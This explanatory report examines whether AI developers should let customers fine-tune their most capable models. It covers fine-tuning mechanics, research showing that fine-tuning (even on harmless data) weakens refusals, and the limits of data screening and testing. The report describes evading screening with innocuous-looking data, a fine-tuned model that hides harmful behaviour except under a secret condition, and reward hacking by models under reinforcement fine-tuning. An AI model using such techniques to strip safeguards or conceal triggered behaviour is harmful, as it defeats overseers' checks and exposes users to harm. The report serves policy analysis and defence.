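# Whether developers should offer fine-tuning of their most capable models

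## Fine-tuning a closed model and the developer's options

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. An insurer might fine-tune a general chatbot on ten years of its own claims letters so that the chatbot writes new letters in the company's format without long instructions each time. The practice is common. OpenAI opened fine-tuning of its GPT-3.5 model to customers in August 2023, and by April 2024, by its own count, thousands of organizations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models.

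People disagree about whether developers should also offer fine-tuning for their most capable models. Fine-tuning a model for a customer's work can weaken its trained refusals, and a more capable model can do more damage without them.

### Weights, training and safety training

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what the function computes. In the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that came next slightly more probable. The resulting model continues text fluently, whether the text is a cake recipe or instructions for making a bomb.

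A second stage of training shapes the model's behavior. According to Microsoft, OpenAI trained GPT-4 using reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Safety training, the part of this stage that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, is itself a form of fine-tuning. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, and later training can change it.

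Developers therefore add protections outside the weights: input and output filters, monitoring, and account bans. "Safeguards" here means both these protections and the trained refusals.

The weights of a closed model stay with the developer or its cloud partners, and customers use the model through a service. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and fine-tune them without the developer's permission. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the time under discussion. Customers who fine-tune a model are downstream developers, a term that covers any company or person who modifies a model another company made.

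### A hosted job from upload to use

With a closed model, the customer sends in data and gets the use of a changed model back. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes the usual process, which starts with the customer building a file of examples that each pair a prompt with the answer the model should give. OpenAI accepts as few as ten examples and advises starting with 50 good ones. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its own cloud, and its *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes ten examples as too few to change responses noticeably and recommends hundreds or thousands.

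The provider then screens the file. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes automated checks for GPT-4o and GPT-4 that look for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. A file that exceeds the set severity fails before training starts, and the customer pays nothing. None of the four categories covers hacking, which has since become one of the abilities that most worry developers.

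Screening also stops customers who see nothing wrong with their data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a file as unsafe for GPT-4.1 mini and several other models, even though it had accepted the same file for GPT-3.5 and its own moderation model had flagged no entry. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens. But the error message listed two possible reasons and didn't identify any offending example, so an honest customer would have to guess what was wrong with the file.

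Training runs on the provider's machines for minutes or hours. Software passes through the file, usually several times (each pass is an epoch), and adjusts the weights to lower a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the customer's answer, and p is the probability the model gives that token. The loss falls as the customer's answers become more probable, and it has no term for safety. Unless the provider adds some protection, the model keeps what it learned earlier only to the extent that the new adjustments happen not to change it.

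Providers often avoid adjusting all of a model's weights. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of numbers to add to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, an addition of rank 16 is the product of a 4,096-by-16 table and a 16-by-4,096 table, so training has to find only about 131,000 numbers. This makes training cheaper, and the provider can keep one copy of the large model plus a small addition for each customer.

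The developer then tests the fine-tuned model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories, including advice on illicit acts, threats, and instructions for self-harm, each with its own pass threshold. If too many of the model's answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. Microsoft tests its customers' models by simulating conversations with them. Both tests can catch only the behavior that their prompts bring out, and OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations as well.

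A customer whose model passes receives a name for it, beginning with "ft:", and uses that name in requests like any other model's. The weights stay on the provider's machines, so the provider can monitor the model and switch it off. In *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI promised to run continuous automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitor their use. OpenAI also retires fine-tuned versions together with their base model, so customers who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose those versions on January 14, 2027.

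### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

The job just described is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example inputs paired with the answers it should give, so someone must be able to write those answers. Reinforcement fine-tuning requires only that someone can grade the model's answers. The customer supplies tasks and a grader, the model attempts the tasks, the grader scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

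Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives the example of putting arithmetic signs between the digits 1 to 9 to make 100. One solution is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 × 9. A grader could compare each attempt with that stored solution, or it could be a short program that calculates the result and so accepts other correct answers, or a second model that scores the attempt. Microsoft and OpenAI offer the method only for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

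The grader is the weak point of reinforcement fine-tuning because a model may find a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Microsoft advises customers to suspect it when scores on training tasks and held-out tasks diverge. Reinforcement fine-tuning probably also makes screening harder. Supervised examples contain the behavior the customer wants, but reinforcement tasks may look harmless even when the scoring rule rewards harmful behavior.

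### What prompts and documents can do instead

Many customers never need fine-tuning. Prompting means putting instructions and examples into the request, and this may be all a customer needs, according to OpenAI's *Model optimization*. In retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant documents at the time of use and, as Microsoft explains, inserts the current information into the prompt. Neither changes the model's weights.

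An instruction to answer in French changes a model's behavior at once, so Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) overstates its case when it asserts that prompting and retrieval "do not change model behavior". The change lasts only while the instruction is in the prompt, where it takes up room and competes with the model's trained habits, including refusal. A user who wants a forbidden answer through prompting has to get around the safety training, whereas fine-tuning can alter the trained behavior itself.

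Fine-tuning has a poor record of teaching models new facts. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used OpenAI's and Google's commercial services to train five models on recent news, invented people, revised medical guidelines and renamed pieces of code. After 30 epochs, OpenAI's models could repeat the new question-and-answer pairs almost perfectly. But on questions that were reworded or that followed from the facts, the five models averaged 37% on new knowledge and 19% on updated knowledge. A model that had learned an invented person's weight mostly could not tell whether that person weighed over 150 pounds, and the best improvement on such questions was from 38% to 45%. The models date from 2024, so the numbers are out of date, but the gap between reciting a fact and using it is worth remembering.

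*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with retrieval on three small open-weight models, using multiple-choice questions about 2024 events absent from their training data. The unmodified models scored 28% to 33%. Further training on the plain text of the articles raised scores to 32% to 39%, while retrieval raised them to 65% to 75%. Supervised fine-tuning did best, at 81% to 88%, but its training questions came from the same articles as the test questions and taught the models the multiple-choice format along with the facts, so some of its lead probably came from practice for the test. For a customer whose documents change every week, retrieval looks like the better choice, and it leaves the model's refusals intact.

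### What customers gain and what they can break

Fine-tuning is more useful for shaping the form and habits of a model's responses than for teaching it facts. Google Cloud recommends it for behavior that is hard to put into words or that prompts produce too inconsistently, such as summaries that must replace every speaker's name with a numbered label. Fine-tuning also saves money because customers no longer have to include examples in each request. OpenAI points out that customers can also train a smaller, cheaper model to do one task well when the large one would cost too much.

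Fine-tuning can also raise accuracy. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini reasoning model* reports that SafetyKit, a content-moderation company, used reinforcement fine-tuning to raise its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly flagged items, from 86% to 90%. Milo, which makes a scheduling tool, improved correctness on complex cases by 25 points. These successes were reported at launch and come from clearly defined tasks with easily checked answers. They are evidence that large gains are possible, but we can infer little from them about the typical customer.

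But a customer may use fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals deliberately, or may weaken them by accident while training on harmless data. According to Stanford HAI, researchers had demonstrated both by 2023. Deliberate removal calls for screening and for knowing who the customer is. Knowing the customer helps much less with accidental weakening, because an honest company can release a weakened model to the public without noticing. How much either matters also depends on marginal risk, the risk that offering fine-tuning adds to what people could already do with the available alternatives.

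Refusing to offer fine-tuning has drawbacks beyond lost sales. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) point out that speakers of languages a model handles badly may depend on someone else being able to train it, and that safety researchers need deep access for some of their work. They also admit that there is little evidence on how large the benefits and risks are.

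### The developer's options

A model's fine-tunability is whether, by whom and how far people can fine-tune it after release. From most to least open, a developer can choose among these:

1. Self-serve fine-tuning of every model, where customers start jobs without individual approval. OpenAI came close in August 2024, when it opened GPT-4o, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes fine-tuning for GPT-4o customization generally available* (2024) called its flagship, to all paying developers.
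2. Self-serve fine-tuning below the frontier only. In December 2025 Google Cloud offered Gemini 2.5 Pro and several smaller or older models for fine-tuning, and nothing from the newer Gemini 3 line.
3. Vetted access, meaning access only for customers whom the developer, a cloud provider or a government has approved. Microsoft lists reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 as a private preview.
4. Licensed weights in a controlled environment. A selected company receives the weights under contract and may train them, on machines and terms that limit what else it can do with them.
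5. Variants that the developer trains itself. Customers ask for a specialized model, or apply to use one, and never run the training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) invites defenders of critical infrastructure to apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that is more permissive about security work.
6. No fine-tuning at all. OpenAI is heading there with its self-serve platform, which will accept no new jobs after January 6, 2027.

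The line between self-serve and vetted access is blurry. To use reinforcement fine-tuning on OpenAI's o4-mini, an organization had to submit photos of someone's identity document and face. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that approval was immediate. The identity check deters some anonymous abuse, but nobody appears to have reviewed what the customer wanted to train, so the arrangement is closer to self-serve than to vetted access.

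The ranking is also based on how many customers may shape the training, and would look different if it were based on how much each customer can do. A company with licensed weights can do things that no hosted service permits, though very few companies will have such a license. Kembery and colleagues warn against treating access as a single scale for much the same reason. They also count fine-tuning services among the reversible forms of access, because a developer can close a service it regrets offering, while nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded.

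### The lag of the tunable model

Developers who offer fine-tuning only on models weaker than their best differ in how much weaker those models are. One rough measure is the tunable model's lag, which is the time between the release of the developer's strongest available model and the release of the strongest model customers may fine-tune.

On May 7, 2026, when OpenAI announced the end of its self-serve fine-tuning platform, its strongest available model was GPT-5.5, released on April 23, 2026. The strongest general model open to self-serve fine-tuning was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* lists as supporting it. GPT-4.1 came out on April 14, 2025, as Willison (2025) recorded that day in *GPT-4.1*, so it was 374 days older than GPT-5.5. Counting o4-mini instead, whose version date is two days later, would make the gap 372 days.

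If we count approved customers, the lag falls to 259 days, because those in Microsoft's private preview could train a version of GPT-5 dated August 7, 2025. The lag was zero for GPT-4o in August 2024, if we take it as OpenAI's strongest model.

The measure counts the lag in days, so the same lag can mean a larger gap in capability when models are improving quickly. The lag also grows whenever a developer releases a stronger model without updating its fine-tuning service, so a long lag can result from either a deliberate safety policy or neglect.

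## The 2023 finding that fine-tuning weakens safety training

In 2022 OpenAI was using its safeguards to argue for lighter regulation. European officials were drafting the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and deciding whether to put general-purpose models in its strictly regulated "high risk" class. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported that OpenAI sent them a white paper in September 2022. In it OpenAI described its usage rules and safety measures and seemed to suggest that these should keep its models out of the high-risk class. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high risk.

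Two months later OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. In its launch post, *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, the company promised to preserve the model's safety features by screening customers' training data with its moderation tool and with GPT-4. In October, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) showed that the screening let openly harmful data through, and that harmless data, which screening was not designed to catch, could also weaken the model's safety training.

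### Two models before and after fine-tuning

The team, from Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM Research and Stanford, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, on their own machines. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

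| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (instructions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

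The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. The team kept each prompt the same before and after training, so the prompts can't explain the increases.

Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had learned to answer harmful requests in general rather than memorizing particular answers. They still did ordinary tasks well. Qi and colleagues infer that safety training had made fairly shallow changes to the models, which would explain why so little further training could undo it.

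A score of 5 is based on what the answer contains, and Qi and colleagues admit they did not assess how much damage anyone could do with it. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo might have answered a request for malware with code that didn't work. The increase in compliance is convincing, but we can infer little from it about the increase in actual harm.

These numbers are out of date. Both models are obsolete, and the team told OpenAI about the results before publishing them so that the company could improve its service.

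### How harmless data weakens a model

Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of instructions and answers that researchers often use to make models more helpful. The team used versions without any safety-related questions. Even so, after one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave maximally harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful requests. The effect was much smaller than with deliberately harmful data, but it appeared in all five combinations of model and dataset the team tried.

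Routine technical choices affected how much safety the model lost. Llama-2 generally lost more when the team trained it on Alpaca with larger adjustments to the weights or with fewer examples per adjustment. Refusals to help with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning weakened more than others, so a customer who tried a few hateful prompts on a fine-tuned model and got refusals could easily conclude, wrongly, that nothing had changed.

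Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may partly forget its safety training while learning something else, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Or the cause may be a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, since a dataset in which every request gets a helpful answer trains the model to comply.

A later experiment helps to narrow down the cause. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model answer the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. If the training procedure were to blame, this should have done about as much damage as training on the original answers. It did far less. With Dolly's questions, the model became slightly safer after the first epoch, though it ended up slightly less safe than it began. So content or formatting that is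 new to the model seems to cause most of the loss. This makes sense, because a model already gives its own answers a high probability, so training on them changes the weights very little.

If that's right, customers face a trade-off between safety and usefulness. Data that resembles what the model already writes is fairly safe to train on, but customers have little reason to pay for that training. The data most worth training on differs most from the model's usual output and probably carries more risk.

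Vetting customers doesn't address any of this. Qi and colleagues give the example of an education company that fine-tunes a model for a school tutoring app. Even if the company uploads only good lessons, the resulting tutor might help a pupil with a request that the original model would have refused. Vetting may help indirectly, since a developer with 20 approved customers can examine each fine-tuned model more closely than one with thousands. But the benefit then comes from the examination, which the developer could also do for unvetted customers.

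One direct remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the customer's data, which the provider of a closed model can require. Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding 500 refusals to Alpaca reduced the rate of maximally harmful answers from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original model's 5.5%, and adding 1,000 did no better. The method worked better with the 100 harmful examples, where adding 100 refusals cut the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Refusals may have helped less with Alpaca because they made up a much smaller share of that dataset.

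### Later results on newer models

Fine-tuning also accidentally weakened safety training in newer open-weight models. Fraser and colleagues, at the National Research Council Canada, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B separately on equal amounts of data from Alpaca and Dolly. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled rose substantially.

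The researchers also repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the examples. After four epochs on Dolly, one copy of the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and another fulfilled 82%. Most earlier experiments had trained each model only once, so small differences between their results may be due to chance. Some of the responses counted as fulfilling unsafe requests were harmless. When asked for insults to use on a relative, one model wrote an inoffensive sentence about the economy, which the benchmark counted as a failure to refuse.

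Results for specialized models are more mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares several medical models with the general models they came from. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than their originals. UltraMedical was consistently safer, which suggests that a careful developer can specialize a model without making it less safe. The result for MedGemma depended on the model's size.

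None of these were frontier models, and Fraser and colleagues note that the effect on larger models still needs study. There is strong evidence that ordinary fine-tuning often weakens the safety training of small open-weight models, but its effect on the best closed models is much less certain because outsiders can rarely fine-tune them and can't see what the provider does during training.

### From the experiment to a policy argument

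In January 2024 the same seven researchers turned their finding into advice for policymakers. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a Stanford policy brief, argue roughly as follows:

1. Companies say that a model is not high risk if its provider forbids dangerous uses, checks periodically for misuse and takes reasonable precautions. Safeguards are therefore the ground for treating such a model more lightly.
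2. Fine-tuning can undo the safeguards, at trivial cost or by accident.
3. A closed model with a fine-tuning service is therefore closer in risk to an open-weight model than it appears, and policymakers should worry less about which kind a model is and more about how people use it.

This mattered at the time because policymakers were considering export controls and other limits on the release of open-weight models. A rule that covered only open-weight models would not have applied to GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though fine-tuning could remove its refusals as easily and cheaply as Llama-2's.

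The second step is the weak point because fine-tuning can remove trained refusals but leaves the provider's usage rules, monitoring and filters in place, and the companies' argument in the first step relied on those too. How close the risks of closed models come to those of open ones therefore depends on how well the remaining protections work. Henderson and colleagues mostly write that fine-tuning brings closed models "closer" to open ones, which their experiments support. At one point, however, they write that it results in "the same risks", which would be true only if the remaining protections had no effect.

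They reply that none of the protections available in early 2024 was foolproof, and that more advanced attacks could get past many of them. They also concede that closed models may be easier to protect in future, though this might reduce privacy.

### What the provider can still do

The provider of a closed model can screen the training data, test the fine-tuned model, filter its answers and close the customer's account. A developer that has published its weights can put conditions in a license, but it can't do any of these things once a copy is on someone else's computer.

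Screening of fine-tuning data worked poorly in 2023. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted all 100 of the team's harmful examples, and the company's public moderation tool flagged only 21% of the harmful answers in them. More thorough screening would have caught more, since GPT-4, given detailed rules, flagged all 100. But the team also wrote ten examples with nothing openly harmful in them. None of the tools they tried, including GPT-4, flagged these, and training on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of maximally harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%. In February 2025, Davies, Winsor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that customers can still evade the screening of fine-tuning data (*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*).

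Screening is even less useful against accidents. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) explains that detectors can remove toxic examples but miss harmless ones that happen to weaken safety, because those contain nothing toxic to detect. A stricter filter would mainly increase the number of honest customers rejected.

Filtering the model's answers looks more promising because the customer's training can't alter the filter. It can stop a harmful answer whether the customer removed the model's refusals maliciously or by accident. The drawback is the loss of privacy that Henderson and colleagues mention, since the provider's software has to read everything the model writes. This could be a serious objection for a hospital or a law firm.

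OpenAI can also enforce its rules by closing accounts, and it warns in *Safety checks* that an entire organization can lose access after repeated violations. Fraser and colleagues ran into this kind of enforcement while testing GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of their test prompts asked for political persuasion. They couldn't resolve the matter before their deadline, so they dropped those prompts. OpenAI was evidently monitoring how customers used its models, but in this case it flagged government researchers who were measuring safety. Account closure also happens only after a violation, and it doesn't repair an honest customer's model.

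Testing the fine-tuned model before the customer can use it is probably the developer's most useful power against accidental weakening, because an honest customer has no reason to hide anything from the test. A dishonest customer can hide harmful behavior. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave maximally harmful answers to only 4.2% of the standard requests, but to 63.3% under a condition that an outside tester would not have known to try. Vetting customers is therefore more useful than testing against people who intend to cheat.

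OpenAI and Microsoft, which now run such tests, set the pass marks themselves, and Microsoft's customers cannot change them. When measurements are as noisy as those of Fraser and colleagues, a model near a fixed pass mark may pass or fail by chance. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a version of GPT-4.1 mini trained to plan data analyses had failed, although the same data and settings had earlier produced a model that passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had since rolled out an update to prevent this. A business that depends on retraining its model every month would want to know how often this happens.

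GPT-4o-mini provides the best evidence that these protections can work. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service on Alpaca and Dolly, the same two collections that had weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, and it fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after training than before. They think OpenAI had built protection into the service, though they couldn't tell whether it acted during training or when the model answered. The comparison with 2023 is loose, since both the model and the benchmark had changed, and it covers only harmless data. Still, it suggests a provider can prevent much of the accidental loss of safety without turning any customer away. The near-parity between open and closed models that Henderson and colleagues described seems to have been due in large part to how little protection OpenAI's service had in its first months.

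Customers still need to know about the problem, because a provider's tests cover a limited set of harms and a tutoring company may care about others. Henderson and colleagues' first recommendation was that providers tell customers that the original safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. They also wanted companies to share their safety data and tools, so that customers could restore what fine-tuning had removed. Most companies kept these private, even when they released the model.

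## OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning, 2023 to 2027

When Qi and colleagues published their results in October 2023, OpenAI was planning to let customers fine-tune a stronger model. It had opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning that August and promised that GPT-4 would follow in the fall. It missed that date, but in August 2024 it let every paying developer fine-tune its flagship, GPT-4o. It has not done the same for GPT-5 or any later flagship, and on May 7, 2026 it announced that it was closing its self-serve fine-tuning service.

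The table shows the tunable model's lag at each stage, measured between the dates the two models became available to developers. GPT-5.5 became available to them on April 24, 2026, a day after its first release, so its lag here is 375 days rather than the 374 given earlier. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog*. The dates for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 come from their earliest version names, 0301 and 0314, which a customer listed in a forum thread, *With gpt-4o being deprecated*. The date for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

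| Date | Strongest model open to self-serve fine-tuning | Strongest OpenAI model available | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | 13 days |
| November 6, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 250 days |
| April 4, 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 250 days |
| August 20, 2024 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0 days |
| September 12, 2024 | GPT-4o | o1-preview | 122 days |
| April 16, 2025 | GPT-4.1 | o3 | 2 days |
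| August 7, 2025 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | 115 days |
| May 7, 2026 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 | 375 days |
| November 18, 2026 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 583 days |

The short lags are misleading because GPT-4 came out 13 days after GPT-3.5 Turbo but was a much stronger model, and o3, unlike GPT-4.1, was a reasoning model. Which model was strongest is also sometimes debatable. OpenAI trained o1-preview for complex reasoning, and a customer who wanted advertising copy might have preferred GPT-4o. Still, GPT-4o is the only model in the third column that OpenAI ever opened to self-serve fine-tuning, so August 2024 looks like an exception to its usual practice.

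### GPT-4 by application only

In November 2023, OpenAI offered an experimental program for fine-tuning GPT-4. OpenAI said in *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) that developers already fine-tuning GPT-3.5 would get the option to apply as the "quality and safety" of GPT-4 fine-tuning improved. This is the clearest case in OpenAI's fine-tuning announcements of the company making wider access depend on safety.

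Quality may have mattered more. OpenAI's preliminary results suggested that it took more work to meaningfully improve GPT-4 through fine-tuning than GPT-3.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands fine-tuning offering and believes in custom AI models for businesses* describes a similar experience at Supersimple, a data-analysis company. Its fine-tuned GPT-4 performed 56% better than GPT-3.5, a smaller gain than the company had seen from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. The new model was also slower and more expensive, and it still did badly on broad, open-ended questions.

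On the same day, OpenAI launched its Custom Models program, in which its researchers would train a version of GPT-4 for a selected organization. The researchers could change every step of the training, and the customer would have exclusive use of the resulting model. OpenAI aimed the program at organizations with billions of tokens of their own data. The Decoder reported a starting price of $2 million.

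In April 2024, OpenAI widened the program by adding "assisted fine-tuning", in which its engineers helped customers prepare data and used training methods that the self-serve platform lacked (OpenAI, *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program*, 2024). SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, spent several weeks on a version of GPT-4 for customer service. Satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5, and the model recognized callers' intentions 33% more accurately.

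Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, went further. Prompting, retrieval and ordinary fine-tuning had not given its model enough knowledge of past cases. OpenAI then trained a model on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of case law, and lawyers preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. OpenAI had invested in Harvey and reported the result itself, which is reason for some caution, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be pure salesmanship. The result is little help in judging self-serve fine-tuning, which Harvey had already found insufficient.

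Custom Models avoided most of the safety problems of the self-serve platform, because OpenAI knew each customer and did the training itself, so it could examine the finished model. But few companies have two million dollars and a billion tokens to put into such a project. OpenAI seems to have regarded the program as the high end of a growing market, since it predicted in the same post that the great majority of organizations would eventually develop customized models.

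### The flagship opened to every paying customer

OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning on August 20, 2024, 99 days after it first released the model and two weeks after it released the version that customers could train. OpenAI called GPT-4o fine-tuning one of the features developers had requested most. Until September 23, it gave every organization a million free training tokens a day, enough for many small jobs.

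OpenAI gave continuous safety tests and customer monitoring as examples of its "layered" protections, so there were presumably others. It knew what Qi and colleagues had found about GPT-3.5 Turbo when it opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning, which suggests it thought its protections outside the weights were good enough for a model of GPT-4o's ability. It didn't publish an argument for that or say what level of ability would have changed its mind.

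It's hard to judge whether OpenAI was right. Its announcements don't include the number of fine-tuned models that failed its tests or the number of accounts it closed. The later experiments on GPT-4o-mini suggest that the service handled accidental damage well, while the UK AI Security Institute's work suggests that a determined customer could still get harmful training data past it. OpenAI kept serving fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o for more than two years, but this is weak evidence that misuse stayed tolerable, because a company may fail to notice misuse and has little reason to disclose what it does notice.

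The advertised gains came from two companies that had tested the service before launch. Cosine fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of software engineers at work, and its coding assistant Genie scored 43.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs and feature requests from software projects. That was the best score at the time, but the benchmark was only a week old. On the full SWE-bench, Genie scored 30.08%, against a previous best of 19.27%. Distyl came first, with 71.83%, on BIRD-SQL, which tests whether a system can turn ordinary questions into database queries.

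These were good scores for August 2024 but are far below what models score now. Even then, they were weak evidence for fine-tuning GPT-4o in particular. OpenAI gave no score for ordinary GPT-4o inside Cosine's or Distyl's software, so we can't separate the effect of the training from that of the software. The runner-up on BIRD-SQL used Granite-34B-Code, an open-weight model from IBM. It scored 70.37%, so a company could have come within 1.5 points of first place without access to OpenAI's flagship model.

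The lag stayed at zero for only 23 days. On September 12 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which customers could not fine-tune.

### New methods in 2025, and no GPT-5

OpenAI kept adding to the service over the next nine months. Customers could fine-tune GPT-4o on images from October 2024, and from December they could train models on pairs of better and worse answers. They could fine-tune GPT-4.1 on the day it was released, April 14, 2025. OpenAI's strongest model that day was probably o1-pro, which had reached developers in March, so for two days the model customers could fine-tune was newer than the strongest one.

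OpenAI added reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini on May 7, 2025. This was the first of its reasoning models that customers could fine-tune, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates*. Accordance, an early tester, reported a 40% improvement on tax and accounting work. OpenAI offered half off the price to customers who shared their datasets, which it could use to improve its future models.

OpenAI set stricter terms for o4-mini than it had for GPT-4o. It limited o4-mini fine-tuning to verified organizations, but on the same day opened fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 nano, its smallest GPT-4.1 model, to all paying developers, as Chris McKay reported for the website Maginative. Verification meant the quick identity check described earlier, so it probably turned few customers away. OpenAI never offered self-serve fine-tuning for o3, which it had released together with o4-mini.

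OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, followed by GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, without offering self-serve fine-tuning for any of them. Microsoft offered GPT-5 fine-tuning to approved customers, so the reason cannot have been purely technical. OpenAI does not seem to have explained the omission publicly, and customers had to infer it from the list of supported models. In early 2026, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, one customer asked on OpenAI's forum what would happen to fine-tuned versions of the model, given that GPT-5 could not replace them.

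### The wind-down

OpenAI is closing the platform to customers in three steps:

- On May 7, 2026, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost the ability to start one.
- On July 2, 2026, so did organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will lose it too.

Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI shuts down their base models, which has already happened for many customers. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set October 23, 2026 as the last day for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. Since o4-mini was the only model that self-serve customers could fine-tune with reinforcement learning, that option ended more than two months before the platform's official closing date.

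OpenAI will shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini models on January 14, 2027. A customer who trains a new GPT-4.1 model on the last permitted day will have about eight days to use it. OpenAI announced the shutdown on October 14, 2026, three months ahead, although its policy on the same page is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models. The policy allows shorter notice if safety or compliance requires it, but OpenAI gave no such reason here.

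The timing surprised customers who had planned around the usual notice. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a forum thread from the time of the May announcement, one customer asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. Another replied that GPT-4.1 had no shutdown date yet and predicted that OpenAI would give six months' warning when it set one.

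OpenAI's recommended replacement for all four models is GPT-6 Luna, which customers cannot fine-tune. Some customers doubt that an untuned model can replace a fine-tuned one. In the thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who used a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write characters complained that prompting and retrieval had not produced a consistent personality. In another thread, a customer complained that general models were never accurate enough for specialized professional work. In a third, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer felt that the change damaged the main appeal of OpenAI's services.

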